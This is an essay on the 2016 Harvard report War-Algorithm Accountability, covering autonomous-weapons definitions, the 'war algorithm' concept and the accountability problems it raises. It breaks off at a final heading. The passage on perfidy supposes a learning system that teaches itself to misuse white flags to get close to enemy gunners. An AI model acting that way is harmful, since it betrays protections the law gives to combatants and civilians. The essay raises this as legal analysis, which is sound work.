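# The "war algorithm" concept in Harvard's 2016 report War-Algorithm Accountability

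## The dispute over autonomous weapons before August 2016

*War-Algorithm Accountability*, by Dustin Lewis, Gabriella Blum and Naz Modirzadeh, is a report on international law and military technology that examines who should answer for software used in war. They published it on August 31, 2016, through the Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC), where Blum was faculty director, Modirzadeh director and Lewis a senior researcher. They coined the term "war algorithm" for such software, meaning roughly any computer code that works through a built system and can operate in relation to armed conflict.

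*War-Algorithm Accountability* was published during a dispute over "autonomous weapon systems" (AWS). An AWS is usually described, loosely, as a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States had not agreed on a more exact definition by 2016, and much of the dispute arose because people used the same term for different machines.

*War-Algorithm Accountability* is 244 pages long, but only about 100 of those are the report proper. Most of the rest is a bibliography of more than 400 sources and two appendices, which chart what states said about autonomous weapons at international meetings in 2015 and 2016. In a 2016 Lawfare review, Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, considered the report a book in all but name and suggested publishing the appendices separately, since he knew researchers would want them. The main text profiles over three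 dozen weapons that at least one commentator had called autonomous. It also covers the positions of France, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. These states had some of the most elaborate definitions, as Blum, Lewis and Modirzadeh (2016) explain in *Accountability for Algorithmic Autonomy in War*, their own short summary of the report.

### The law and the forum

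International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, applies once violence reaches the legal threshold of armed conflict. Fighting between states meets that threshold, as does sustained fighting that involves organized armed groups, but a riot does not. IHL tolerates far more killing and destruction than peacetime law does. For that reason, according to PILAC's executive summary, a malfunctioning or hacked machine may do much more damage in war than in peace.

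Several IHL rules call for judgment. Soldiers may not attack civilians, and when in doubt they must presume that a person is a civilian. Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no formula for what counts as excessive. War-Algorithm Accountability leaves open, in its conclusion, whether an algorithm could ever make such assessments.

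These general rules cover every weapon, old or new. States have also written treaties about particular weapons, including chemical and biological weapons, anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. The most relevant treaty here is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. It is a framework to which states can add protocols, each with rules for another kind of weapon, and they had adopted five by 2016. One protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. It came out of a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal working body that states set up under the treaty, and it gave hope to people who wanted to stop autonomous weapons before armies had them.

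### From a 2012 report to the Geneva meetings

Roboticists and philosophers had argued about autonomous weapons through the 2000s, but Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, date the start of the high-profile public debate to November 2012. On November 19 of that year, the advocacy organization Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic released *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", or killer robots.

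The clinic that helped write the 2012 report and PILAC, the program that published *War-Algorithm Accountability*, are separate bodies within the same law school. The clinic campaigned for a ban, a position that Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh of PILAC did not take.

*Losing Humanity* popularized sorting weapons by the human's role in the decision to fire. With a human "in the loop", the weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command, a definition that DiNapoli (2026) still cites in *The End of the Loop*. With a human "on the loop", the weapon acts by itself while someone watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it acts without human input. The campaigners opposed the last group, as well as any weapon whose human supervisor has too little time or information to override it effectively.

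Two days later, on November 21, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first public policy on autonomy in weapons. No other country had announced such a policy, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Ban advocates did not welcome the directive. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Gubrud (2012) wrote that on a first reading it looked like a rejection of a ban, since it presumed that the United States would develop and use these weapons under certain guidelines.

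The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in April 2013 with the declared aim of a pre-emptive ban. Later that year the subject reached the CCW's agenda, according to a 2021 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. From 2014, states met annually in Geneva for informal expert discussions of "lethal autonomous weapons systems". In July 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers and other scientists endorsed an open letter that warned of an AI arms race and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

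That last phrase had a short history. The British advocacy group Article 36 brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Its attraction is that it moves attention from the machine to the people around it. Nobody has to decide how clever a weapon is; the question becomes what a person must know, and be able to do, before and during an attack. About two dozen states had endorsed the idea by the Geneva meeting of April 2016. (The authors write "about" two dozen in one passage and "over" two dozen in another.)

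It was much less clear what the states had endorsed. A commander might approve a type of target, a stretch of sea and a two-hour window, then launch a weapon that finds its own targets within those limits. Participants who looked for human control in the "wider loop" of planning and targeting might well accept this, but anyone who wanted a human decision behind each individual attack would reject it. The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", was looser still, because the appropriate level could be low.

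Meanwhile, armed forces were investing in autonomy. By 2013, leaders of the US Navy and the Department of Defense had named autonomy in unmanned systems a high priority. In March 2016, the Dutch foreign and defense ministries stated that autonomous weapons would have a role if the country's forces were to stay technologically advanced. The April 2016 meeting ended with a cautious recommendation that the December review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) "may decide" to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject. The conference did set up the group, but this was still uncertain when the report came out.

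### "Ban" and "regulate"

By then most commentators described the dispute as a contest between two camps.

People who wanted a ban argued that letting a machine decide to kill dehumanizes war, and that it makes war easier to wage, since a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers has less reason to hold back. They also argued that fully autonomous weapons could never comply with IHL, so the weapons are unlawful in themselves and states should prohibit them in advance. And they worried that if such a weapon kills civilians in a way that neither its programmer nor the commander who launched it intended or could foresee, there may be no human who is guilty of a crime, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Human Rights Watch made this "accountability gap" a central part of its case. It published replies to its critics in May 2014, and later expanded them into rebuttals of 16 objections.

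The other camp, which includes Anderson and Waxman, started from existing law. States have developed fairly extensive rules on life and death in war, and those rules bind whoever uses a weapon, whether or not a treaty names that weapon. Many in this camp also thought a ban was politically hopeless because too many governments and companies had an interest in the technology. They thought effort would be better spent regulating it and monitoring its use. They also pointed out that the technology is modular. The components that guide an attack may also have harmless or life-saving uses, which a broad ban could prevent.

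The dispute was partly about whether machines could ever comply with IHL. The claim that they *never* will is a strong one, and it was awkward to make in 2016 because in March the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, a feat that people had thought at least a decade away. Leading scientists disagreed about where the limits lay. But the moral objection to delegated killing does not depend on any forecast, since someone could object even to a machine that applied the law perfectly. Those who favored regulation also had a weak point, because rules need enforcing. As recently as December 2015, the parties to the Geneva Conventions, the core IHL treaties, had failed to agree on a new forum to look at compliance.

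In PILAC's executive summary, Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh called the division into two camps "overly simplistic". Members of each camp disagreed among themselves, and a number of thoughtful contributors belonged to neither. The camps' positions also overlapped, because many in the regulation camp held that existing law can prohibit the use of a weapon. A person could therefore oppose a new treaty and still think certain autonomous weapons were already illegal.

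War-Algorithm Accountability's more serious criticism was that the two sides had not agreed on what to prohibit or regulate. Even the proposals for a ban differed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted to outlaw "fully autonomous" weapons, while the scientists' letter sought to ban "offensive" ones beyond meaningful human control. A defensive gun that fires with nobody supervising it might fall under the first ban but not the second. Official discussions were inconsistent too, with headings that ranged from "lethal autonomous robots" to the very broad "intelligent partnerships".

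### Two governments, two definitions

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. This includes "human-supervised" systems, which an operator can stop but which can fire without the operator. A system is only *semi*-autonomous if it is meant to engage just those targets that a human has selected. It may find, track and rank targets on its own, and even time the shot, provided that a person decides which of them to attack.

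The American test is about who picks the target, so a fairly simple machine can pass it. The Department allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets. It also allowed autonomous systems to use some non-lethal means, such as electronic jamming, against equipment. Almost any more ambitious system needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. The directive did not cover mines or cyber operations, although the UN disarmament office's page *What are LAWS?* gives mines as an example of weapons with autonomous functions.

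The British definition came earlier, in the Ministry of Defence's March 2011 doctrine note on drones, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. It said an autonomous system must be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system understands what its commander is trying to achieve, perceives its surroundings, and chooses among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. The note described such systems as "in effect" self-aware, with a human level of situational understanding. It classed a machine that follows pre-programmed rules as merely "automated", however complicated the rules and whatever its manufacturer calls it. It concluded that no unmanned aircraft then in service or in development was autonomous.

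The American and British definitions classify Phalanx differently. Many warships carry this radar-guided gun as a last defense against incoming missiles, and SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) treats it as a standard example of short-range air defense. The crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile, so in automatic mode the system searches for threats, selects the tracks that meet its criteria, and fires. The sailors switch it on and can switch it off. It is a human-supervised autonomous weapon system under the American definition, but only automated under the British one, because it applies rules and does not understand intent. (The British note is about aircraft, but its drafters expected many of its principles to apply on land and at sea.) The Washington think tank CNAS (2015) counted at least 30 countries that had defensive systems with supervised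 autonomous modes.

The British approach has some merit. Its definition was intended to mark the point at which a machine's individual actions stop being predictable, which is also where questions of responsibility become hard. But no existing weapon met the definition. When the ministry repeated it in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), it added that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". That promise was easy to make because such machines may never exist. In *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, Article 36 objected that the definition pushed the problem far into the future and left weapons close to use out of the discussion.

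The Pentagon reissued its directive in January 2023 with the definition essentially unchanged, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). Britain has withdrawn both doctrine publications, and in 2024 its government declined to adopt any official definition, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Building a smarter smartbomb* (2024).

In 2016, governments still disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon, and the effect of a ban depended on the definition. A ban without exceptions on everything the Americans called autonomous would have outlawed missile defenses that dozens of countries relied on, while a government could have signed a ban using the British definition without giving up anything. Lawyers can usually begin assessing a new weapon without knowing how it works inside, because they can identify the relevant rule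 and start applying it. Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh thought lawyers could not do this with autonomous weapons, because nobody had settled what kind of thing was being classified.

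## What the report means by a war algorithm

Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh wanted a category that people could use without first settling what autonomy is. They define a war algorithm as any algorithm that is "expressed in computer code", "effectuated through a constructed system", and "capable of operating in relation to armed conflict". The definition contains neither "autonomous" nor "weapon". This is an advantage because, as *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) points out, there is still no universally accepted test for a fully autonomous weapon.

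### The three conditions

The Royal Australian Air Force's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2021) describes an algorithm as a sequence of instructions that turns inputs into outputs. Long division and a printed checklist are both algorithms in this sense. The first condition for a war algorithm, that it be written in computer code, excludes every procedure that people carry out in their heads or on paper, including written orders and military doctrine. The code can be as simple as a few fixed rules or as sophisticated as a neural network (a program that gets its behavior from training on examples).

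"Effectuated through a constructed system" means that the code takes effect through something that has been built. This second condition excludes code that no system runs, such as a program printed in a journal. PILAC's executive summary lists turrets, missile systems and crewed or uncrewed vehicles as examples of constructed systems, "among many others". In *War algorithms and international law*, an interview for the humanitarian workers' association PHAP, Lewis explained that the phrase avoids the question of what counts as a robot.

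It is less clear whether an ordinary office computer is a constructed system. The examples in *War-Algorithm Accountability* suggest that it is. The war algorithms it describes as "on the horizon" include programs that would interpret social media to generate strategic options and others that would detect intruders on networks of commercial sensors, and neither kind needs a gun or a vehicle. But Margolin, in *War Algorithms Will Save Lives Unless They Kill Us All*, quotes a narrower description from Lewis, in which the code works through a manufactured platform that can gather information and help make a choice. A computer that only adds up columns of figures might not fit that description.

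The third condition concerns what an algorithm can do, regardless of its purpose or whether anyone has used it in a war. Lewis told Margolin that an algorithm qualifies even if nobody designed it for armed conflict. The report's remarks on technology suggest why. Much of the relevant software begins in companies and universities, gets cheaper quickly, and can then serve almost anyone. A test based on purpose would miss navigation software that a firm wrote for delivery vans and an army later installed in supply trucks. Waiting until an algorithm was used in war would also be too late, because the report calls for accountability for design and development as well.

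The drawback of this choice is that hardly any useful software fails the third condition. Even the legal threshold of armed conflict excludes almost no software from the definition. The software of a police drone that has only flown over riots is a war algorithm, because the drone could also fly over a battlefield. The threshold still determines whether IHL governs a particular flight.

### A narrower concern inside the definition

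Alongside its definition, *War-Algorithm Accountability* states a "foundational technological concern" that is easily confused with it: that a constructed system may be able, "without further human intervention", to help make and carry out a "decision" or "choice" of a war algorithm. The report reduces this concern to two "core ingredients", an algorithm in computer code and "a suitably capable constructed system". The word "suitably" reintroduces autonomy. A program that draws a map for a soldier meets the definition but does not raise the concern, because it carries nothing out.

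The wording is awkward because a system that only *helps* make a choice presumably leaves the rest of it to somebody or something else, yet no human is supposed to intervene further. The report probably means that people may set the goal and the limits in advance, and other programs may contribute, but nobody has to step in once the system is running.

An algorithm does not have to learn to meet the definition or raise the foundational concern. Learning becomes relevant only in what PILAC's conclusion calls the "current crux", which is whether anyone can regulate technologies, especially "self-learning" ones, that make choices people may be unable to anticipate or explain, or that seem to replace human judgment. A missile defense that follows fixed rules is a war algorithm and can act by itself, but it is far from the hardest case to regulate.

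### Six cases

The verdicts in this table are a reading of the authors' wording and not rulings that they made.

| Case | Is it a war algorithm? | Can it help make and carry out a choice without further human intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's missile defense | Yes | Yes, in automatic mode |
| A self-driving car | Yes | Yes |
| Software that allocates food aid | Yes | Only if nobody has to approve the result |
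| A defense ministry's payroll program | Probably | Only in a trivial sense |
| A targeting method worked by hand | No | No |
| A general-purpose language model | Yes, once it is running | It depends what people connect it to |

*War-Algorithm Accountability* gives missile defense as an example of a war algorithm that is decades old. Christopher Ford, a military professor at the US Naval War College, told Margolin that the Phalanx gun could engage four or five missiles in half a second. The American and British definitions of autonomy classify Phalanx differently, but this doesn't affect whether it counts as a war algorithm.

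Whether a self-driving car's software counts as a war algorithm depends on the word "capable" in the definition. Software that can steer a car through traffic could presumably steer a military truck. Anderson, too, read the analysis as covering self-driving cars apart from any military use of them. *War-Algorithm Accountability* uses such cars to illustrate how a built system can gather large amounts of data and then act on an algorithm's output. One research car it describes has four laser sensors on its roof that together record up to 2.5 million points a second.

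Lewis gave PHAP the example of algorithmic systems that might allocate food, clean water and shelter among people in need. He counted these among the war algorithms that humanitarian organizations may come to depend on. A human still intervenes if the software only proposes a distribution list and an aid worker approves it. If the software dispatches the trucks itself, the narrower concern applies, and a bad output could leave a village without food.

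The payroll program seems to meet the written definition. It is code, it runs on a constructed system, and it pays soldiers during a war, and *War-Algorithm Accountability* includes algorithms for "any other function related to war". It might not meet Lewis's spoken version, because calculating a salary is barely a choice. Nobody in this debate is worried about payroll, so a definition that includes it needs some further way to identify the algorithms that matter.

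The opposite problem arises with the targeting method worked by hand. Suppose an officer scores buildings from a printed table, with points for antennas, guards and night-time traffic, and recommends an attack on any building above 20. This is an algorithm, possibly a terrible one, but it isn't a war algorithm because it isn't in computer code. If someone enters the same table into a computer that displays the recommendations, it becomes a war algorithm, with the same errors. There is some reason to draw the line at code, since someone can ask the officer why she trusted the table, while software can apply it to thousands of buildings before anyone asks. But a bureaucracy can also follow a bad procedure quickly and without thinking.

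A general-purpose language model fits the definition, though less neatly than Phalanx does. Programmers write the code that trains and runs the model, but its behavior comes mostly from numbers produced by training. This should not disqualify it, because "War-Algorithm Accountability" explicitly includes self-learning systems. A file of those numbers has no effect through any system until someone runs it. The running model can then summarize intercepted messages or suggest targets, whatever its maker intended. If a person reads the answer and decides what to do, the model has not carried out any action itself. The narrower concern applies if someone connects the model to software that can send orders or move equipment.

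### Four legal concepts under strain

A payroll program and a weapon that learns may both be war algorithms, but they don't pose the same legal problems. Blum and colleagues wrote in their September 2016 summary that "some" algorithms seem to challenge concepts that the law of war and related systems of accountability depend on: attribution, control, foreseeability and reconstructability. The executive summary singles out self-learning algorithms. Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2017) wrote "many" instead of "some" in *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic-Warfare Team* the following June, but they still wrote only that these algorithms "may" pose challenges.

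Attribution means connecting an act to whoever is responsible for it. Suppose a university publishes an image-recognition program, a company adapts it, and a militia with foreign backing installs it on a drone that then bombs a clinic. A court may have to decide whether the foreign government is responsible and whether any individual committed a crime. A state is responsible for what its own army does, whatever tools the army uses, so attribution is difficult mostly when people outside the army are involved. Lewis and colleagues noted that universities and technology companies with no tradition of military research often help build war algorithms, so there may be many such outsiders.

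Control depends on how much a person can actually influence what happens. An operator supervising thirty drones that divide up targets among themselves might have four seconds to cancel an attack, and it's hard to say that she controls each strike. According to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), such reduced control opens the "accountability gap". A court could also make the opposite mistake and blame her for everything. PILAC's conclusion cites M.C. Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for the failure of a complex system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

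Foreseeability concerns what people could have predicted. A program that learned to recognize rocket launchers from summer footage might label snowplows as launchers in winter, to the surprise of everyone who built it. A commander who cannot predict the program's behavior has little basis for the estimate of civilian harm that IHL requires before an attack. Some surprises are avoidable. Someone could have tested the program in snow, and a court might reasonably ask why nobody did.

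Reconstructability is the ability to work out afterwards what happened and why. After a strike on a wedding, investigators might recover the drone's video and the score its software gave the target, but be unable to tell what in the video produced the score. If the developer has since retrained the software and kept no copy of the old version, they cannot repeat the result either. Armed forces can preserve the video and the exact version of the program, then rerun it with changed inputs to see what affects the score. A commentary in Responsible Statecraft therefore overstates the problem when it calls the basis of any algorithmic targeting decision unknowable, by design, to commanders, lawyers and courts. In Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* (2026), Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI makes the more careful claim that AI makes violations much harder to trace and attribute in practice,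 without arguing that the law disappears.

Human judgment can be opaque too. Lewis and colleagues admit that the law's value judgments are hard for human analysts, but people can receive training beforehand and face consequences afterwards, however imperfectly. They found it unclear what "training" or "accountability" would mean for a war algorithm. In machine learning, "training" means adjusting a program until it scores well on examples, which does not teach it the law.

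### Is the category too broad to regulate?

Ford responded that an algorithm "is just a computer program", and that military systems have used algorithms for decades without any special problem. He thought the interesting questions began with machine learning. By the same reasoning, a single rule for all algorithms would be either absurdly strict for payroll software or too loose to be useful for a weapon that learns. Even closely related technologies may need separate treatment. SIPRI (2025) compared autonomous weapons with decision-support systems, software that informs a human's military decision without itself applying force. It set out three options: add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a new process for it, or take no specific approach.

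Lewis described the concept to PHAP as a "lens", and the authors say they were not proposing a single rule. He said that looking at the technical ingredients might help people identify what *can* be regulated and then argue about what *should* be, though he called this an assumption. In Margolin's article, he also says that "war algorithm" is a way to frame technologies that, in the authors' view, deserve scrutiny and possible regulation, and is not a legal or technical term of art. Calling something a war algorithm therefore does not make it unlawful or even suspicious.

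This answers the simplest form of the objection, because a hospital inspector can examine everything in the building and still apply different rules to surgical instruments and food. It also explains why *War-Algorithm Accountability* could use such a wide definition, since an overly broad definition does less harm when it guides a study than when it sets the scope of a ban.

*War-Algorithm Accountability* complains that legal analysis of autonomous weapons could not proceed without a "threshold classification". Its own concept of a war algorithm supplies a threshold, but almost everything passes it, so lawyers must still sort what the concept covers before they can say which rule applies to what. The report's crux about self-learning systems does part of that sorting, and it is close to where Ford would have started. The report also sometimes treats the concept as more than a lens. PILAC's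 executive summary suggests that states might make and enforce "war-algorithm rules of conduct". Anyone drafting such rules would first need a narrower definition, or at least a list of exceptions.

### Can a machine "decide"?

Another objection is that saying an algorithm decides whom to attack may lead people to think that the algorithm, rather than a person, had the duty to decide well.

Kgomosotho (2025) gives a detailed version of this worry in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI that the Dutch government initiated. The note does not discuss *War-Algorithm Accountability* or the term "war algorithm", but it criticizes the phrase "AI decision-making", among other things. Kgomosotho argues that under IHL, a decision to use force is a process that runs from classifying a target, through starting the attack,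 to stopping it if circumstances change, for example if a soldier surrenders. The law requires people to verify targets, take precautions and cancel unlawful attacks. Saying that a machine "decides", or that it "complies with" the law, suggests that it could take over those duties, and may tempt its users to stop checking.

He objects to calling someone the "commander" of an AI system for similar reasons. A commander's criminal responsibility for subordinates' crimes presupposes that the subordinates are people who can understand orders and whom the commander can punish. A machine is not a subordinate in this sense, so he would ask directly whether its operator or programmer committed a crime. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, instead propose that courts recognize "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators" to close the accountability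 gap. So describing machines as agents does not have to excuse humans, and a legal fiction might even extend their liability. But a commander could also claim that most of the fault lay with the digital co-perpetrator.

Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh were plainly aware of this problem. In the executive summary they put "choices" and "decisions" in quotation marks, and usually "replacing" too when they write about replacing human judgment. They ask who should answer for power *over* an algorithm, and they note that humans design, develop and deploy the technology. In a later chapter, Lewis took the view that international law presupposes that humans, not artificial agents, act under it. Kgomosotho could agree with all of these points.

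Quotation marks are a weak safeguard, however. They were already missing from the abstract posted online on September 12, 2016, which refers to "a decision or choice of a war algorithm". *War-Algorithm Accountability* also leaves open whether algorithms could ever make IHL's value judgments. Kgomosotho thinks this is the wrong question, because the law assigns those judgments to humans however capable machines become. He also thinks that IHL gives no support for programming them in advance. That legal claim is contested, and it is hard to reconcile with the automatic defenses that dozens of countries already use, unless one treats shooting at missiles as a special case.

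His advice about words is easier to accept. It takes little effort to write that the software classified a truck as a launcher and that an officer relied on the classification, and this wording makes it obvious whom to question. But modest language can also mislead. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues discussed a Pentagon project whose first task included a "data-labeling effort" for drone video from Iraq and Syria. A label of "combatant" or "civilian" may determine whether soldiers think they can lawfully attack the person in the picture, even though labeling sounds like clerical work.

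## Why the report looks beyond weapons, and whom it would hold to account

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave out software that labels drone video, because such software doesn't attack anyone. Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh thought such omissions were a mistake. They give several reasons for studying more than weapons, but some of those reasons don't support the wider scope.

The argument starts with the complaint that lawyers could not analyze autonomous weapon systems (AWS) without an agreed classification. *War-Algorithm Accountability* says in its executive summary that usage varied widely. Some people used the term for an automated component of an existing weapon, while others meant a platform that can sense, learn and launch attacks by itself. Even if all of this is right, it shows only that states need a better definition of AWS, and gives no reason to discuss detention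 or medicine.

The report adds that algorithms seem to be the key ingredient in most of what people discuss as AWS. This is a good reason to study code as well as hardware, but states could agree with that and still regulate algorithms only when they guide an attack.

Another reason to look beyond weapons is that much of the technology is modular and "dual-use" (it has both civilian and military uses). The authors warn that focusing on weapons alone might therefore thwart regulation. An inspector who looks only at finished weapons could miss a targeting program that soldiers can load onto a survey drone in an afternoon. This supports examining components and earlier stages of development, but it doesn't support extending the inquiry to hospitals.

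Finally, the report argues that war involves much more than attacks. Armies also guard and transport prisoners, treat the wounded, move supplies and let relief convoys through. Lewis also gave PHAP the examples of crowd control in occupied territory and robotic surgery controlled by a distant doctor. Mistakes in these activities can kill people or keep them locked up. This is the main reason for widening the subject, and it would hold even if states agreed on a perfect definition of AWS.

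A wider category also leaves several obstacles to regulation in place. In its conclusion, *War-Algorithm Accountability* partly attributes the lack of regulation to states' poor technical knowledge, their unwillingness to share secret technology, and uncertainty about who would gain most from it. A government that won't explain how its missiles choose targets is unlikely to be more open about its intelligence software.

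### The Defense Science Board's five problems

In June 2016, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, identified five "stretch problems" in autonomy. It considered these goals hard but not too hard, and hoped that pursuing them would bring new capabilities into wide use sooner. PILAC cites them in its conclusion as evidence that more war algorithms were coming. The last column of this table is an interpretation of the Board's descriptions.

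| Goal | What the system would do | Is it a weapon function? |
|---|---|---|
| "Future loop options" | Interpret social media and other mass data, and quickly generate strategic options | No |
| Autonomous swarms | Overwhelm an enemy with large numbers of cheap machines that cooperate | Mostly |
| Intrusion detection | Find attackers hidden in the traffic of commercial sensors and devices | No |
| Cyber-resilient vehicles | Check and restore a military vehicle's own systems during a cyberattack | No, though the vehicle may be armed |
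| Planning of air operations | Continuously plan and replan missions and allocate resources | Partly, since it may plan attacks but fires nothing |

Only the swarms are fairly clearly weapons. The news site ExecutiveGov described another of the Board's proposals as an early warning system for studying global social movements. Such a system could lead a government to misread a peaceful protest, and no weapons treaty would cover the error. The list is only modest evidence, though, because the Board's subject was autonomy in general, and some of its goals were likely to have nothing to do with weapons.

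Other parts of the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* are better evidence, especially on modularity. The Board proposed that 10 to 40 medium-sized drones fly over scattered ground troops and divide the work among themselves. Soldiers would request help through an app or an earpiece. The drones could carry cameras, jammers, radio relays or weapons, and the Board wanted a standard design that accepted interchangeable payloads. It recommended a three-year, $40 million experiment with at least ten aircraft, which would at first carry a harmless substitute for the weapons. Much of the software would presumably be the same whether a drone carried a camera or a bomb.

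The study also illustrates dual use. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, had adopted commercial software that handled orders and awarded contracts almost by itself. According to the Board, this and other improvements helped the agency raise its sales to the forces from $17 billion to $46 billion over 15 years without adding logistics staff.

### The case for keeping to weapons

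One detail of the drone proposal supports focusing on weapons. The Board thought the aircraft could work without a communications link to their users and commanders, except when lethal force was a factor. Even enthusiasts for modular machines treated killing as a special case, because a death can't be undone the way a lost supply truck can be redirected. Lewis himself told PHAP that the focus on weapons was "understandable" because of their lethality and destructiveness.

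Weapons also had a forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), while military software in general had nothing comparable. The authors acknowledge that the CCW was the only ongoing, open-ended regime that states could use to address additional types of weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) counted 94 countries at the CCW's April 2016 meeting, up from 87 in 2014 and 90 in 2015, and considered this turnout unusually high for an informal meeting of experts.

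Weapons are also easier to write rules about. An attack usually has a time, a place and somebody who ordered it. A negotiation over every algorithm with a function in war would have to cover missiles, ambulances and payroll together, and almost every government would find something to object to. Even without a settled definition, the weapons forum agreed on a few principles, which are thin but more than the complaint about classification would suggest. By 2019 its expert group had accepted that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must retain responsibility for their use (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2022).

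The authors reply that they never asked anyone to stop working on weapons. They object that the forum limits states to discussing weapons while other uses of the same technology spread, and in 2016 they also doubted that states would give it enough political backing. Lewis thought that the concept of war algorithms might even help efforts to regulate autonomous weapons.

This is a good answer to the view that only weapons matter, but it is less persuasive against the view that weapons should come first. States can negotiate about weapons in Geneva and discuss detention software in another forum, though they would have to create one.

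### Noll's doubt about law itself

Gregor Noll, a scholar of international law based in Sweden, also thinks that people pay too much attention to the machines. Kendall's *Law's Ends* (2019) explains his view that the worry about killer robots distracts from the wider digitalization of war and from "the thinking that shapes them". Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh could accept most of that. But Noll draws a much bleaker conclusion, quoted in Gordon's *On the Future Perfect of Artificial Intelligence and War* (2021): "It is not possible to subject algorithmic forms of warfare to the law."

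His main reason is that a neural network never considers what a rule means, so a legal command cannot address it. In the tradition he describes, law is a text that exists outside any one person, and people have to study it, argue about it and apply it. Developers train a neural network on sample data, and then it runs without doing any of this.

Noll also believes that modern weapons combine people and machines so thoroughly that nobody can single out who acted. Writing for his research group in *Digitalized Warfare* (2017), he reports that these systems contain no identifiable agents who could have intentions or bear responsibility. He criticizes the debate on a ban for assuming that states can outlaw such technologies "by fiat".

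Noll also argues that no one can test whether AI makes war more or less humane, because that would require a parallel history in which armies fought the same wars without it. He therefore regards the use of AI in war as a wager with other people's lives. This argument is easier to accept than his philosophy of law. Armies can test components and run exercises, but an exercise won't show how an enemy adapts over ten years.

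Gordon cautions that Noll's blunt sentence is a little misleading on its own, because Noll rejects the choice between humans ruling technology and technology ruling humans. Even so, the argument about study and execution seems to show at most that software cannot obey the law. Landmines can't obey the law either, but many states have joined a treaty that bans their governments from making or laying anti-personnel mines. Kendall observes that international law has traditionally addressed the state, which consists of many people but answers collectively. The difficulty Noll sees in finding the responsible agent is much more serious for criminal trials, where prosecutors need a particular person.

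Kendall has a different objection to relying on law. She argues that European powers developed the modern law of war while they were dividing up colonies, and that it still protects some populations better than others. She doubts that people living beneath autonomous weapons would benefit much even if states managed to bring those weapons under this law. She puts more hope in engineers who refuse to build military AI.

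### What existing law covers

*War-Algorithm Accountability* is less pessimistic about law than Noll, but it doesn't treat law as sufficient. It found no rule of customary international law specific to AWS, "at least not yet". Such a rule forms when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it.

General rules of international law still apply, and *War-Algorithm Accountability* discusses international humanitarian law (IHL), human rights law, international criminal law, the law on when states may use force, and space law. It concludes that IHL and international criminal law already address many of the concerns about autonomous weapons, though perhaps not all. The bigger problem is enforcement, because in practice states and individuals rarely have to answer for violations.

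*War-Algorithm Accountability* lists four of the IHL judgments that algorithms may be unable to make. One is whether there is doubt about a person's civilian status. A program might give an 83 percent probability that a man is a fighter, but the law does not specify whether the other 17 percent amounts to "doubt". Another is whether the expected civilian harm from an attack would be excessive. If destroying a bridge would probably kill six civilians, the program needs some way to compare those deaths with the bridge's military value, and the two have no common unit.

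The prohibition of perfidy bars fighters from killing an enemy by leading him to trust that the law protects him, or that he must protect them, and then betraying that trust. Pretending to surrender is the standard example. A system that learns from experience might learn that enemy gunners stop firing at anything with a white flag, and start using white flags to get closer. To avoid this, it would need some understanding of what the gunners believe and why the law protects that belief.

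Finally, an army may destroy civilian property only if the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. Demolishing a row of houses might shorten a supply route by an hour, but that convenience would not make the demolition necessary. A planning program that minimizes delivery time would not account for this distinction unless somebody had found a way to build it in.

War-Algorithm Accountability acknowledges in its notes that these concerns came from the debate about autonomous weapons, and it cites a Swiss paper for two of them. This rather weakens its claim that the AWS framing had largely prevented meaningful analysis, because the Swiss had identified precise legal questions without waiting for an agreed definition.

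According to SIPRI (2023), states seem to agree that IHL lets people use autonomous functions to support and partly carry out such judgments, within limits. The question may therefore be less whether software can judge excessiveness by itself than how far an officer may rely on it. Brehm (2019), in *Targeting people*, writes that an attacker must be able to assess the expected civilian harm and to suspend or cancel a disproportionate attack. An officer can hardly do that if the software shows only that the attack is approved.

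### One detention camp and three kinds of accountability

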